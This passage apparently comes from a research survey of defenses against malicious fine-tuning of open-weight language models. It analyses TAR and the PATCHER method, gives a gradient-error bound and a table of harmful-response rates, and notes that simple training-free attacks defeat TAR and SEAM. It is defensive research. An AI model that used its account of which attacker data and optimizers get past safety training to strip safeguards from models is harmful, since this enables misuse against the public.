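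The argument shows that these defenses come with no guarantee beyond the region the developer prepared, though a model may still resist attacks outside it. TAR, for example, withstood some attacks that were far longer than the simulated ones. Researchers need to measure how far protection extends for each defense and each optimizer.

The new experiments only partly fit the argument. If a defense holds near the released weights and fails farther out, harmfulness should rise later in a defended model than in an undefended one. In most of the 72 runs, it rose during the first pass over the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. The defenses therefore seem to have hardly worked against this attack, rather than failing only after further training. A direct test of the explanation would compare how far the weights had moved when harmfulness began to rise with the distance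 each defense had trained for.

*One Step to the Side* also conjectures that lasting protection would require removing the harmful capability itself. The experiments do not test this, because none of the six defenses belongs to the survey's information-removal group or filters the training data. The conjecture is plausible for knowledge that an attacker would struggle to supply. It is harder to apply to refusals, since a model that can explain chemistry to a student already has much of what it needs to answer a harmful question about chemistry.

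### Simulating longer attacks

A developer who accepts the argument about regions could still try to protect a larger one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method for this called PATCHER. It simulates a long attack on all the weights and records the total change δ. The defender then minimizes

αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

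where L_safe is the loss on safe answers and α sets the balance. TAR's fresh simulation for every update becomes too expensive when the attacks are long, so PATCHER uses the same δ for many updates.

The paper supports this with a bound on the error in the defender's gradient, relative to the exact gradient for the attack that actually comes. For a small learning rate η, the bound is roughly

η [M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

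Here T_train and T_test are the numbers of steps in the simulated and real attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. Longer simulations shrink only the second term. If all three constants equal 1 and the real attack takes 1,000 steps, lengthening the simulation from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers the bound from 1,900η to 1,000η. The remaining error comes from omitting the attack's Hessian factors, as TAR does. The bound assumes that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent with the simulation's data and learning rate, so it does not cover a change of optimizer.

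In the main experiment, the attacks trained all the weights of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests that the attacked model answered, first with ordinary safety training and then with PATCHER. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are two further sets of harmful requests.

| Attacker's training data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56 → 18 | 39 → 18 | 59 → 27 |
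| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70 → 37 | 30 → 19 | 67 → 48 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76 → 71 | 25 → 16 | 71 → 57 |

PATCHER helped in every cell, which none of Vaccine, Booster or TAR did. But the 53% to 68% reductions in the paper's summary all come from the first row. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO as data, the reduction on AdvBench was 6%. Because attackers choose their own data, the last row is the most relevant one for planning a defense.

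A defense that withstood every optimizer could still leave a model open to misuse. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised the share of harmful replies from models protected by TAR or SEAM to between 16% and 96% without any training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures in three open-weight models.
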